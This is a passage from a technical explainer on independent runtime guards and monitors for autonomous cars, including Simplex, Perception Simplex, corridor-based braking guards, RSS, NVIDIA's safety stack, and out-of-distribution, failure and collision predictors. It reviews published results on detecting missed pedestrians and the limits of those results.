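An engineer can apply the same three-way diagnosis to a pedestrian system, using pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether a person crosses. The car must have enough room to stop, because otherwise a collision is weak evidence of a fault in the controller.

1. **Is the pedestrian represented?** In a modular system, the engineer checks whether the object list contains the person in the right place. For an end-to-end network, the engineer trains a simple classifier on its internal representation and tests it at sites that were not used to train it. The classifier should also estimate the person's distance, because knowing that someone is present is not enough to plan a stop. Success shows that the information is available, though not that the controller uses it.
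2. **Can the controller produce a stop?** The engineer supplies the pedestrian's true position and motion, either as input or as a constraint on the path, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the car still plans to drive on, the fault may lie in the range of available commands or in how the controller generates them.
3. **Does the pedestrian change the command?** The engineer first varies the pedestrian's distance while holding the car's speed history fixed, then does the reverse. Braking should begin earlier for a nearer person and at higher speeds. The engineer should also include people who stay on the sidewalk, to check for false braking.

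The third test has to measure clearance as well as the change in the path, because a path can change a great deal and still be unsafe. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into real driving scenes, scores the two separately for this reason. Clearance can also mislead, as when Cercola and colleagues repeatedly fed the same image to VaVAM, another driving model, and its paths stopped entering obstacles only because they had become too short to reach them. Any promising result therefore needs a closed-loop run, in which the car has to stop for the pedestrian and then continue once the road is clear.

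The answers determine what to fix. If the pedestrian is not represented, the system needs a better detector or another sensor. If the pedestrian is represented and the controller can stop but doesn't, more detector training is unlikely to help. The developer could instead change the reward, train on more scenes where keeping the same speed leads to a collision, or add a constraint on the path like the one tested on Alpamayo-1.5.

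## Building an independent guard that can apply the brakes

The constraint that kept Alpamayo-1.5 from hitting stopped vehicles used exact positions from the simulator. In a real car, a runtime guard has to get that information without relying on the network whose mistakes it is meant to catch. Many guard designs start from an idea that engineers already use in aircraft, where the best control software can be too complicated to verify.

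### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture consists of a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a rule for switching to the simple one when safety requires it. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but unverified. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

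A driving command is harder to check, because no quick test can show that it is correct. Sha's solution is for the system to reject any command that might take the vehicle into a state from which the simple controller could not recover. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal controller is complex, its backup uses control laws from the older 747, and the aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

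In a car, the simplest backup is full braking. Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking begins and a maximum deceleration of 7.5 m/s². It needs 11.7 meters to stop. If the guard checks the road ten times a second, the car moves 1 meter between checks. When a pedestrian is 12.2 meters ahead, the car can still stop, but only 11.2 meters will remain at the next check, so the guard has to brake now. At 15 meters, it can wait for the next check, even if the controller is accelerating gently.

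Later versions change parts of this scheme. Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs, so the backup can use powerful methods that are hard to verify. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger for switching, a monitor that measures how uncertain the system's behavior has become.

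The switching rule needs correct information about the vehicle's situation. An aircraft can measure its own speed and attitude, but a guard in a car also needs the pedestrian's position. If the guard takes its list of obstacles from a detector that has missed the pedestrian, it will calculate that the road is clear and leave the controller in charge.

### What makes a guard independent

A guard can avoid this problem if it has its own sensor, algorithm and computer, and the authority to apply the brakes. Each of these protects against a different failure, but some causes can still make the main system and the guard fail together.

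| What the guard has | Failure it protects against | What can still defeat both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensor | a dirty camera or a blind spot | dense fog; a parked van that hides the pedestrian |
| Its own algorithm | a pedestrian unlike the training data | a wrong assumption that both algorithms share |
| Its own computer | a software crash or overload | a shared power supply or data network |
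| Authority over the brakes | a controller that keeps accelerating | worn brakes or ice |

Running a second copy of the same network on another computer would protect against a hardware fault but not a missed pedestrian, because both copies would make the same mistake. Using a different algorithm helps but isn't enough on its own. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarizes Sha's argument that reliability depends less on the diversity of components than on a simple, reliable core.

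Shared causes of failure can matter more than the error rate of either system. Suppose the main detector misses one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 and the guard misses one in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 crossings. But if one crossing in 10,000 takes place in fog too thick for either sensor, both will miss the same pedestrian about 11 times as often.

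The guard must also stay independent when the main software malfunctions. Sha lists three properties that engineers should verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. A guard that shares a processor with the neural network could send its brake request too late if the network uses too much computing power.

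### Perception Simplex: comparing two lists of obstacles

Bansal and colleagues applied the Simplex idea to perception. Their guard, Perception Simplex, finds obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm and compares them with the objects the main detector reports. They focused on missed obstacles after reviewing four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of the crashes, the software failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion. In the fourth, the Uber crash in Tempe, the software kept changing the pedestrian's label.

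The guard does not classify anything. Bansal and colleagues justify this with a short argument about sets. If O₁, O₂ and so on are the areas that obstacles occupy, the car avoids a collision as long as its position x is outside all of them:

x ∉ O₁ and x ∉ O₂ and … is the same condition as x ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ …

Computing the right-hand side requires only the total occupied area. The car doesn't have to distinguish pedestrians from mailboxes, or even separate one obstacle from the next. Classification still helps with prediction, since a pedestrian, unlike a mailbox, may step into the road.

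Bansal and colleagues represent each obstacle by the line on the road that the car must not cross. The guard needs to know little else about the obstacle's shape, and height matters only if the car could pass underneath. The guard may place the line too close to the car, which causes unnecessary braking, but it must not place the line too far away by more than a fixed margin.

They also argue that the guard can ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another, because a car that avoids the nearer obstacle also avoids the hidden one. This works for a car behind a wall but not for a child behind a van, who can run out after the guard has classified the van as no threat.

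### When the lidar is certain to find an obstacle

A conventional algorithm has the advantage that engineers can work out what it will detect. One such algorithm, Depth Clustering, uses data from a spinning lidar, which sends out a vertical stack of beams. It computes the slope of the line between the points where neighboring beams land. The slope is close to 0 degrees on a flat road and close to 90 on the front of an upright object. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

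Bansal and colleagues prove that, on flat ground and without sensor noise, the algorithm always marks an upright object that two beams hit. Let α be the slope from the last point on the road to the first point on the object. The slope changes by α at the first point on the object and by 90° − α at the second. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more. If only one beam hits the object, the algorithm detects it when α exceeds 10°.

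The height of a beam at a distance D from the sensor is

H = h − D tan ξ

where h is the height of the sensor and ξ is the beam's downward angle. The main lidar on the cars that collected Waymo's public dataset is 2.18 meters above the ground and has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be about 17 centimeters apart in height at a distance of 30 meters, so at least two would hit any object 34 centimeters high. This is the kind of bound that nobody can calculate for a neural network.

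Bansal and colleagues extended the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised objects, hills and sensor noise. In the cases they plotted for Waymo's lidar, any object at least half a meter tall was guaranteed to be detected within the lidar's 75-meter range. That includes a standing toddler but may not include a person lying in the road.

The bound holds only if at least one beam lands on the road in front of the object, which excludes anything closer than 6.7 meters to Waymo's main lidar. Additional sensors mounted lower down could cover that area. The surface must also reflect enough light, and fog, rain, smoke or dust must not block the beams. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, which would reduce a 75-meter range to 7.5 meters in haze and 75 centimeters in dense fog. With the half-second delay used above, a car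 with a 7.5-meter range could stop in time only at 27 km/h or less.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. An error in the later steps, which group points into objects and filter out noise, could still hide an obstacle.

### Deciding whether to brake

Perception Simplex makes its decision whenever either list of obstacles changes:

1. It takes an obstacle from its own list and checks whether the main detector has reported something that covers enough of it at about the right distance. If so, it moves on to the next obstacle.
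2. If the main detector has missed the obstacle, the guard works out everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
3. If that area overlaps the car's planned path at the same moment, the guard applies the emergency brakes.

The guard brakes only for obstacles that the main detector has missed. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a deer jumps in front of the car. The guard brakes if the detector misses the deer, but releases the brakes if the detector then finds it. It does this even if the car is about to hit the deer, because it can't determine whether swerving or braking would cause a worse collision. The guard would also not brake for a pedestrian if the controller received her position but failed to brake. As published, the design also can't monitor an end-to-end network that produces no object list.

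### Tests of Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues checked the lidar algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labeled obstacles, counting each object once per lidar scan. The researchers removed 5,194 that were too close for the algorithm and then those that posed no collision risk, which left 7,565. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these to the algorithm's detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected them all. In 153 cases the human-drawn label was too large or in the wrong place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two pieces.

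Zero misses in 7,565 is a good result, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because consecutive scans of the same object are not independent tests. All 10 split detections, for example, came from one vehicle in consecutive scans. If each of the 16 scenes counts as one test, the result is compatible with a miss in up to 17 percent of scenes. The published counts also combine pedestrians with vehicles and cyclists, and they leave out false detections, so they can't be used to estimate how often the guard would brake unnecessarily.

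For the braking test, the researchers simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle. They tested three versions of the system at eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 meters, running each combination 10 times for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first version, the main software drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, which gave the best result physically possible. In the third, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the main detector's output, leaving the guard to respond.

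Below the safe speed of 17.7 m/s derived earlier, the guard had the same outcomes as a car that braked fully from the start, including collisions that no system could have prevented, such as those at 15 m/s from 10 meters away. Above the safe speed, the guard had more collisions than that car because it was no longer guaranteed to detect the vehicle early enough.

The calculated limit is slightly too high. It assumes 10 milliseconds of computing delay, but the slowest measured times for the guard's two steps add up to 48 milliseconds. It also leaves a margin of only 10 centimeters, while the check on Waymo's data accepted distance errors of more than a meter at this range. Allowing for both would lower the limit to about 17.0 m/s, before adding any time for the brakes to respond.

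All of these runs used a stationary vehicle, and the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian walking into the car's path. The guard might brake for such a pedestrian because its collision check accounts for movement, but Bansal and colleagues did not test how often it would brake in time.

### A guard that monitors the car's path

The guard that Pan and colleagues described in November 2026 requests braking for an obstacle in the car's path whether or not the main system has detected it, so it can respond both when the main system misses a pedestrian and when the controller fails to brake for one.

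The guard is part of an experimental vehicle in Munich. The vehicle's main system uses a roof-mounted lidar, cameras, radar and satellite positioning. The guard has its own small computer and can apply the brakes. Its separate lidar, mounted low on the front of the car, covers a nearby area that the roof lidar can miss.

The two systems are only partly independent. The guard receives the planned path from the main system, so it monitors the wrong part of the road if the car departs from that path. Dense fog could also impair both lidars, and both systems use the same brakes.

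### The area the car will sweep

In a turn, a car's body sweeps over a wider strip of road than its wheels do. Suppose a car is 2 meters wide and its front bumper is 3.8 meters ahead of its rear axle. If the middle of the rear axle follows a circle with a radius of 8 meters, the outer rear corner is about 9 meters from the center of the circle and the outer front corner is 9.8 meters from it. A guard that monitors only the strip between the rear corners would miss a person standing in the outer 80 centimeters of the car's path.

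Pan and colleagues avoid this by calculating where all four corners of the car will go as it follows its planned path. At each point along the path, the software takes the outermost position that any corner reaches while some part of the car is alongside that point. It joins these positions to form the left and right edges of the corridor. It then cuts off the corridor at the braking distance and discards lidar points outside it, so the small computer has less data to process.

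The researchers compared this corridor with two simpler shapes in a simulator. They placed a stationary cylinder, 0.6 meters high and 0.7 meters across, at the outer edge of the car's path. The car approached at up to 30 km/h, on a straight road or in turns with a radius of 6 to 26 meters. Without braking, it would have hit the cylinder in every trial.

| Monitored area | Cylinder never detected | Collision after a braking command |
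|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 0% | 36.1% |
| Strip traced by the two rear corners | 57.7% | 1.0% |
| Full corridor | 0% | 0% |

The parallelogram covered too little of the outer side of tight turns, so the cylinder often entered it only when the car was too close to stop. The strip missed the cylinder in most trials, mainly in turns with a radius of 16 meters or less. Its low collision figure is misleading because it counts only collisions that followed a braking command. When the strip missed the cylinder, there was no command, and the car would have hit the cylinder.

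The full corridor succeeded in every trial, but the obstacle stood still and the car followed its planned path. Pan and colleagues also checked the corridor on recorded campus drives, where it stayed aligned with the car's path despite sensor noise and errors in the car's estimated position. They did not measure detection rates on those drives.

### From an object in the corridor to a brake request

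The software groups the lidar points inside the corridor into objects, tracks them from scan to scan and discards those too small to matter. It then assesses each remaining object in two ways.

Geometric evidence depends on where the object is. The guard checks whether it occupies the emergency envelope, which is the part of the corridor within

s = vτ + v²/(2a) + buffer

of the car's front, where τ is the time reserved for the brake command to take effect. This is the stopping distance with a little added. At 30 km/h, with 0.35 seconds of delay, 7.5 m/s² of braking and a buffer of half a meter, the envelope is about 8 meters long. A sufficiently wide object that stays inside it for two scans in a row, a tenth of a second apart, triggers braking. The guard can use this test before it has a reliable estimate of the object's speed.

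For timing evidence, the guard uses that estimate to predict when the front of the car will reach the object and whether the object will still be in the corridor then. Suppose the corridor is 2 meters wide and a pedestrian 0.4 meters wide is 1 meter left of its center, walking right at 1.5 m/s. If the car will arrive in 1 second, the pedestrian will be 0.5 meters right of the center and still in the way. If it will arrive in 2 seconds, she will have left the corridor, so the timing evidence does not support braking. The guard updates this prediction with every scan, but a pedestrian who suddenly stops halfway may leave it little time to react.

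If the object will still be in the corridor, the guard calculates how long it can wait before it must brake fully, and what fraction of the available braking the situation requires. If either value stays critical for three scans, the guard brakes.

Sometimes neither kind of evidence is conclusive by itself. The guard then combines a geometric score G and a timing score T, each between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − G)(1 − T)

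The guard brakes if R is at least 0.89 for two scans and the object will still be in the way. Two scores of 0.7 give an R of 0.91, which is enough, but scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give only 0.88. The guard either requests hard braking or requests nothing.

### Results with a crossing target

Pan and colleagues tested the decision rule in 200,000 simulated crossings. The target was about the size of a pedestrian, 0.5 meters long and 0.4 meters wide, and crossed at 0.5 to 3 m/s while the car traveled at 3 to 30 km/h. The simulation gave the guard the target's position and speed, with some random error, only after the target entered the corridor. The test therefore did not cover whether a lidar would detect a real person.

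The researchers sorted the trials by what would have happened without the guard. They called a collision unavoidable if the car would have hit the target even if it had braked at the first scan that showed the target in the corridor. The number of commands in the unavoidable cases below is calculated from the published total of 39,475.

| Outcome without the guard | Trials | Trials with a braking command |
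|---|---|---|
| No collision | 71,497 | 799 (1.1%) |
| Avoidable collision | 34,663 | 26,276 (75.8%) |
| Unavoidable collision | 93,840 | 12,400 (13.2%) |

The 75.8 percent is the share of avoidable collisions in which the guard commanded braking at any time before contact. Pan and colleagues do not report the share it prevented. The commands came on average only 0.35 seconds before the projected impact, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond and longer to reach full force. A command that late would slow a car traveling at 30 km/h by roughly 4 km/h at best. Many of the 26,276 commands may therefore have come too late to prevent the collision.

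The guard reacts late partly because it waits for repeated scans to avoid false braking. After three scans, the geometric test can no longer trigger the brakes by itself, and for a target as narrow as a pedestrian, the timing test indicates urgency only when the gap is small. Pan and colleagues accept this delay because they expect the main system to handle a crossing pedestrian who is visible for several scans. They intend the guard for sudden intrusions that the main system can't process in time. But if the main detector keeps missing a pedestrian in plain view, the guard may not brake in time either.

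The unavoidable cases make up 73 percent of the trials that would have ended in a collision. They point to another limit of the guard, which, like the three-level braking rule, responds to a person only once they are in the car's way. Monitoring a wider area would give earlier warning but would also include people waiting on the sidewalk, for whom the car should not brake hard.

A second set of 200,000 trials used a vehicle ahead that braked. The guard missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or 0.05 percent. That figure applies to a large object already on a stable track and does not measure how well the guard protects pedestrians.

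### Rules for a safe distance

Other researchers have tried to define precisely when a car is driving safely. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. It specifies minimum distances ahead and to the side. For a car following another road user in the same direction, the minimum distance ahead is

d = vρ + ½pρ² + (v + pρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

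or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, p the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it is certain to apply afterward. The speed of the road user ahead is u, and c is the hardest they might brake.

For a pedestrian standing in the road, u is zero. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of 7.5 m/s², the RSS distance is 22.0 meters. The ordinary stopping distance with the same delay and brakes is 19.8 meters. The RSS distance is 2.2 meters longer because it allows for the car accelerating during the response time.

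A formula like this makes the assumptions explicit, so engineers and regulators can argue about each value. But it needs the pedestrian's position. If the detector has missed her, there is no distance to compare with the 22 meters, so no violation is detected. If the detector places her 3 meters too far away, the car can be closer to her than the rule allows even though the measured distance complies.

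More elaborate methods also depend on detecting the person. Pan and colleagues describe work by Pek, Althoff and others in which a car follows its intended path only while it also has a fail-safe path that avoids every place other road users could reach. This can protect against a bad plan, but the calculation leaves out anyone missing from the list of road users. Bansal and colleagues make this criticism of planning and risk-assessment methods in general.

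An independent guard that finds obstacles with its own lidar could use the RSS distance to decide when to brake. It would have a precise definition of danger and information that does not depend on the main detector.

### NVIDIA's learned driver and its safety stack

NVIDIA's two-stack platform resembles the Simplex architecture. NVIDIA says that in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving, while the conventional safety stack adds redundancy and limits what the car may do. The CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance, so a human must still supervise it.

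In its June 2026 description of the related Halos software for robotaxis, NVIDIA says the safety functions follow fixed rules and include automatic emergency braking. A separate software layer isolates critical functions so that failures elsewhere can't reach the vehicle's controls. This corresponds to the first of Sha's three requirements.

Constellation Research lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented in January 2026. According to TechInformed, Huang said that when confidence is low, this evaluator decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system." The switch therefore depends at least partly on confidence.

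Such a rule would work if the network's uncertainty rises when it encounters something unfamiliar, but it would not be enough if the network misses a pedestrian and still assigns high confidence to a clear road. In that case, the conventional stack has to detect the person and brake without waiting for the evaluator. NVIDIA's description suggests that its emergency braking can do this, but the company does not explain which command takes precedence when the two stacks issue conflicting ones.

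The public evidence is mostly about the whole car or the process used to develop it. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA had the highest overall score of any car that the European crash-test program Euro NCAP tested in 2025. TechSpot gives its pedestrian-protection score as 93 percent. That score combines automatic-braking tests with measurements of how badly the front of the car would injure someone. A high score is good evidence about the car as a whole, but it does not show whether the safety stack would correct a mistake by the learned driver.

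Kani also reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process and that TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety of the driving software under United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. NVIDIA's operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, but that standard covers malfunctions and does not address a working system's failure to detect a pedestrian.

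NVIDIA also offers Halos SAFE, a set of tools and procedures for collecting safety evidence from simulation, road tests and cars in service. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that Halos SAFE is not a certification and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. Driverless operation will provide more evidence, but Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that the European robotaxi, van and truck projects using NVIDIA's platform were not yet full commercial services as of October 2026.

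NVIDIA's descriptions do not include the figures needed to judge the guard itself: how often the conventional safety stack overrides the learned driver, how often it fails to do so when it should, and how often it brakes unnecessarily. The company could measure missed overrides with the method Bansal and colleagues used, deleting a pedestrian from the learned driver's input in simulation and recording whether the safety stack still stops the car.

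## Monitoring the network and correcting its output

Perception Simplex and the Munich guard find obstacles with their own lidar methods. Other guards leave obstacle detection to the neural network and try to identify its errors. They can examine the network's input, its internal activity, its agreement with other detectors, or whether its output might lead to a collision.

The detector's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether it has missed a pedestrian, because it may draw no box around a missed pedestrian and so give no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested flagging a lidar scan when its highest confidence score was low. This identified scans with missed road users less well than chance, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high scores.

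### Detecting unfamiliar images

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution input, on the theory that a network is more likely to fail on it. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested this idea on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a learned controller used the estimate to brake from starting speeds of 90 to 100 km/h. The training images included only light rain. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 meters and the braking car hit the stopped one.

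Like SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, their monitor compresses and rebuilds each image, using a network called an autoencoder. The monitor repeats five steps for every image, 20 times a second:

1. It rebuilds the image ten times, with small random variations.
2. It gives each version a nonconformity score, a measure of how strange the image is. Here the score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image.
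3. It converts each score into a conformal p-value, which is the share of calibration images that score at least as high. These images come from the same conditions as the training images, but the autoencoder did not train on them.
4. It combines the ten p-values into one number, which is large when many of them are small.
5. It adds the logarithm of that number to a running total, subtracts a fixed amount, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

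Suppose ten calibration images have scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, and a new image scores 5.5. Four of the ten calibration images score at least that much, so the new image has a p-value of 0.4 and looks ordinary. An image that scores 9 has a p-value of 0.1, and one that scores 15 has a p-value of 0. Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images, which allows much finer distinctions.

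If new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images, about 5 percent of them will have a p-value below 0.05. An alarm on every such image would therefore go off about once a second in normal driving. This is why the monitor accumulates evidence. The formula for step 4 is

M = ∫₀¹ εp₁^(ε−1) × εp₂^(ε−1) × … × εp₁₀^(ε−1) dε

where ε is only a variable of integration. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2, while ten p-values of 0.01 give about 180 million. In one of the published settings, each image changes the running total by log M − 6, the total cannot fall below zero, and the alarm threshold is 156. With natural logarithms, the ordinary images leave the total at zero. The strange ones add 13 each, so the alarm comes after 12 images, or 0.6 seconds. In one run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign badly and the p-values dropped, but they recovered once the car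 had passed the sign.

With this setting, the monitor raised no false alarms in 108 runs with light rain and detected all 92 runs with heavier rain. The alarm came on average 0.93 seconds after the rain exceeded the training range. A car at 95 km/h travels about 25 meters in that time. Each run ended at the alarm, so the test did not show whether braking at that point would have prevented a collision.

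These results are less impressive than they look. A run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 runs without a false alarm add up to only about 13 minutes of driving. Also, rain changes the whole image, whereas a distant pedestrian 15 pixels high and 5 wide covers only 0.03 percent of a 640 by 400 pixel image. Even if the autoencoder erased that person completely, the total error would hardly change.

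### Why an unfamiliar image may be harmless and a familiar one dangerous

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their monitor on black lines painted on the road to mislead an end-to-end controller. It raised an alarm in all 105 runs, and the car crashed in 69 of them. In the other 36, the image was unfamiliar but the car didn't crash.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show the same thing in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, using a standard control problem in which a small neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. When they changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, the motion was often very unlike the training data, but in many cases the network still kept the pole upright. Similarly, an unusual billboard by the road can make an image unfamiliar without affecting pedestrian detection.

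The opposite case, a wrong prediction on a familiar input, is more dangerous because a novelty monitor is not designed to flag it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that networks often make mistakes even on their own training data. For example, a detector may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing at night even when the scene closely resembles thousands of training images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is new. They found that very good results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety.

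### Predicting that the detector has missed someone

A developer can train a monitor directly on the detector's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, labeled images by whether the detector YOLOv8 had found every person in them. Their monitor compares the detector's internal activity with a representation of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It is trained to make the two match when the detector found everyone and differ when it missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm when the mismatch is large.

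The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in a standard set of photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues set each monitor to reject about 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Among the images that their monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5 percent of people. Three novelty monitors, which reject unfamiliar images based on the same detector's internal activity, barely raised the figure, to between 65.1 and 65.5 percent.

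The advantage shrank on images with rain, snow or fog, where the new monitor reached 71.4 percent and the novelty monitors reached 67.3 to 68.3 percent. These monitors only reject images and don't find the people the network missed, so when an image is rejected, the car has to slow down, stop or use another sensor.

Results from driving data are weaker. Yatbaz and colleagues developed TRIM, a monitor that examines a lidar detector's internal activity over four successive scans to predict whether the detector has missed any road user within 50 meters ahead and 5.5 meters to either side. The detector had missed at least one in 15 percent of the test scans. When set to catch 95 percent of those scans, TRIM also raised false alarms in 76 percent of the scans without a miss, so only about 18 percent of its alarms would be correct. When set to catch 80 percent, it still raised false alarms in half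 of the scans without a miss. Using several scans helped, since a version limited to one scan had a false-alarm rate of 82 percent when set to catch 95 percent of the scans with a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM as a supplementary signal that requires little computation, not as a standalone safeguard.

### Agreement between detectors

When detectors disagree about the same scene, at least one is wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for automated cars that uses such disagreement to detect errors. The design compares detectors only within a Safe Zone, an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about objects that don't matter, or that only one sensor can reach.

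Within the zone, the software compares the detectors' outputs for each object's class, distance and size. An object passes to the next stage only if a majority of the detectors confirm it. If one detector's output differs too much from the others, the system excludes it and records the data for later training.

A majority rule removes false detections well but can also discard a correct detection of a pedestrian. Suppose three detectors each miss 10 percent of pedestrians and each report a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 percent of images, and their errors are independent. The table compares a majority rule with one that accepts any single report.

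| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Images with a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% |
| At least two of three agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Any one of three reports | 0.1% | 3% |

If only the lidar detector finds a person in dark clothing, the majority rule discards the one correct report. A safer design would treat this disagreement as a reason to slow down. Both rules fail if all three detectors miss the same pedestrian, because the monitor detects no disagreement. Shared errors can also cause an independent guard to fail.

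Aslam and colleagues tested the design on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot, using one camera detector and one lidar detector. With only two detectors, the system could detect a disagreement but not settle it by majority vote. In the test, the researchers placed a box bearing a picture of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera detector labeled the box a truck, the lidar detector did not classify it as a vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was a real obstacle.

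The design also includes a novelty monitor. In a second scene, it flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the detector with data from that encounter, the detector recognized the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the system can learn a scene it has encountered, but not that it would recognize others lying on different roads. The evaluation was qualitative, with no error rates, and did not cover the planned switch to a conventional lidar method when the networks become unreliable.

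### Predicting a collision

A monitor can also estimate whether the car is about to hit something, without measuring novelty. Lin and colleagues' method predicts the car's motion over the next five time steps. It calculates a safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the distance the car must keep. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor compares this margin with an allowance based on recent prediction errors. It raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than the allowance, for example if the margin is 0.2 meters and the allowance is 0.25 meters.

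The monitor adjusts the allowance while the car drives, to cover the error 90 percent of the time. It raises its working coverage target by 0.45 percentage points after each error that exceeds the allowance and lowers it by 0.05 points after each one that doesn't. These changes balance when one error in ten exceeds the allowance. The 90 percent coverage is guaranteed for any kind of input, but only as an average over a long period. It gives little assurance about the next second, which matters most when a pedestrian steps out.

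Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated model car in a hallway, with part of its lidar data missing. The monitor predicted 48 percent of unsafe moments without an allowance, 56 percent with the adaptive allowance, and 94 percent after retraining on data from the new conditions. The share of alarms that were correct fell from nearly 100 percent to 76 percent. In a racing simulation with five other cars, the final version predicted 98 percent of unsafe moments, but 41 percent of its alarms were false. Neither test included pedestrians, and the monitor received the exact position of every obstacle, so the tests did not cover missed detections.

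*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trained a network to predict collisions from the messages inside Apollo, Baidu's open driving software. The network takes in the detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands over five successive time steps, and estimates the risk of a collision within 3 seconds. Detection errors can therefore affect both Apollo and the network, as they would in a real car. The tests in CARLA covered a highway with cars cutting in and an intersection with crossing traffic, again without pedestrians.

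The researchers chose alarm thresholds that gave false alarms at 5 percent or 1 percent of safe moments on a separate set of runs. At the 5 percent setting, the monitor detected 48.9 percent of the moments within 3 seconds of a collision on the highway and 64.8 percent at the intersection. An alarm based on time to collision detected none on the highway and 35 percent at the intersection.

A low false-alarm rate per prediction can still mean false alarms on most drives, because the monitor makes 20 predictions a second. The table shows how many runs contained an alarm, calculated from the published rates.

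| Scene and alarm rule | Target rate | Collision runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, one prediction | 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, one prediction | 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Highway, three in a row | 1% | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |
| Intersection, one prediction | 5% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection, one prediction | 1% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| Intersection, three in a row | 1% | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

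At the most sensitive setting, the monitor raised an alarm before or during nearly every collision, but also in about four out of five safe runs. The median warning on the highway came 4.2 seconds before the collision. The labels mark only the last 3 seconds as dangerous, so at least half of these warnings began at moments labeled safe. Some may have been early warnings, and others may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision. An alarm this frequent might justify easing off the accelerator, but not braking hard.

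EvoEye then searches for simulated scenes where the monitor's predictions are most wrong and retrains the monitor on them. After six hours of this, at the 5 percent setting, the monitor detected 56.4 percent of dangerous moments on the highway and 75.0 percent at the intersection. The same amount of random testing improved the monitor less. A developer could use the same search with pedestrian scenes.

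### Correcting a distance estimate

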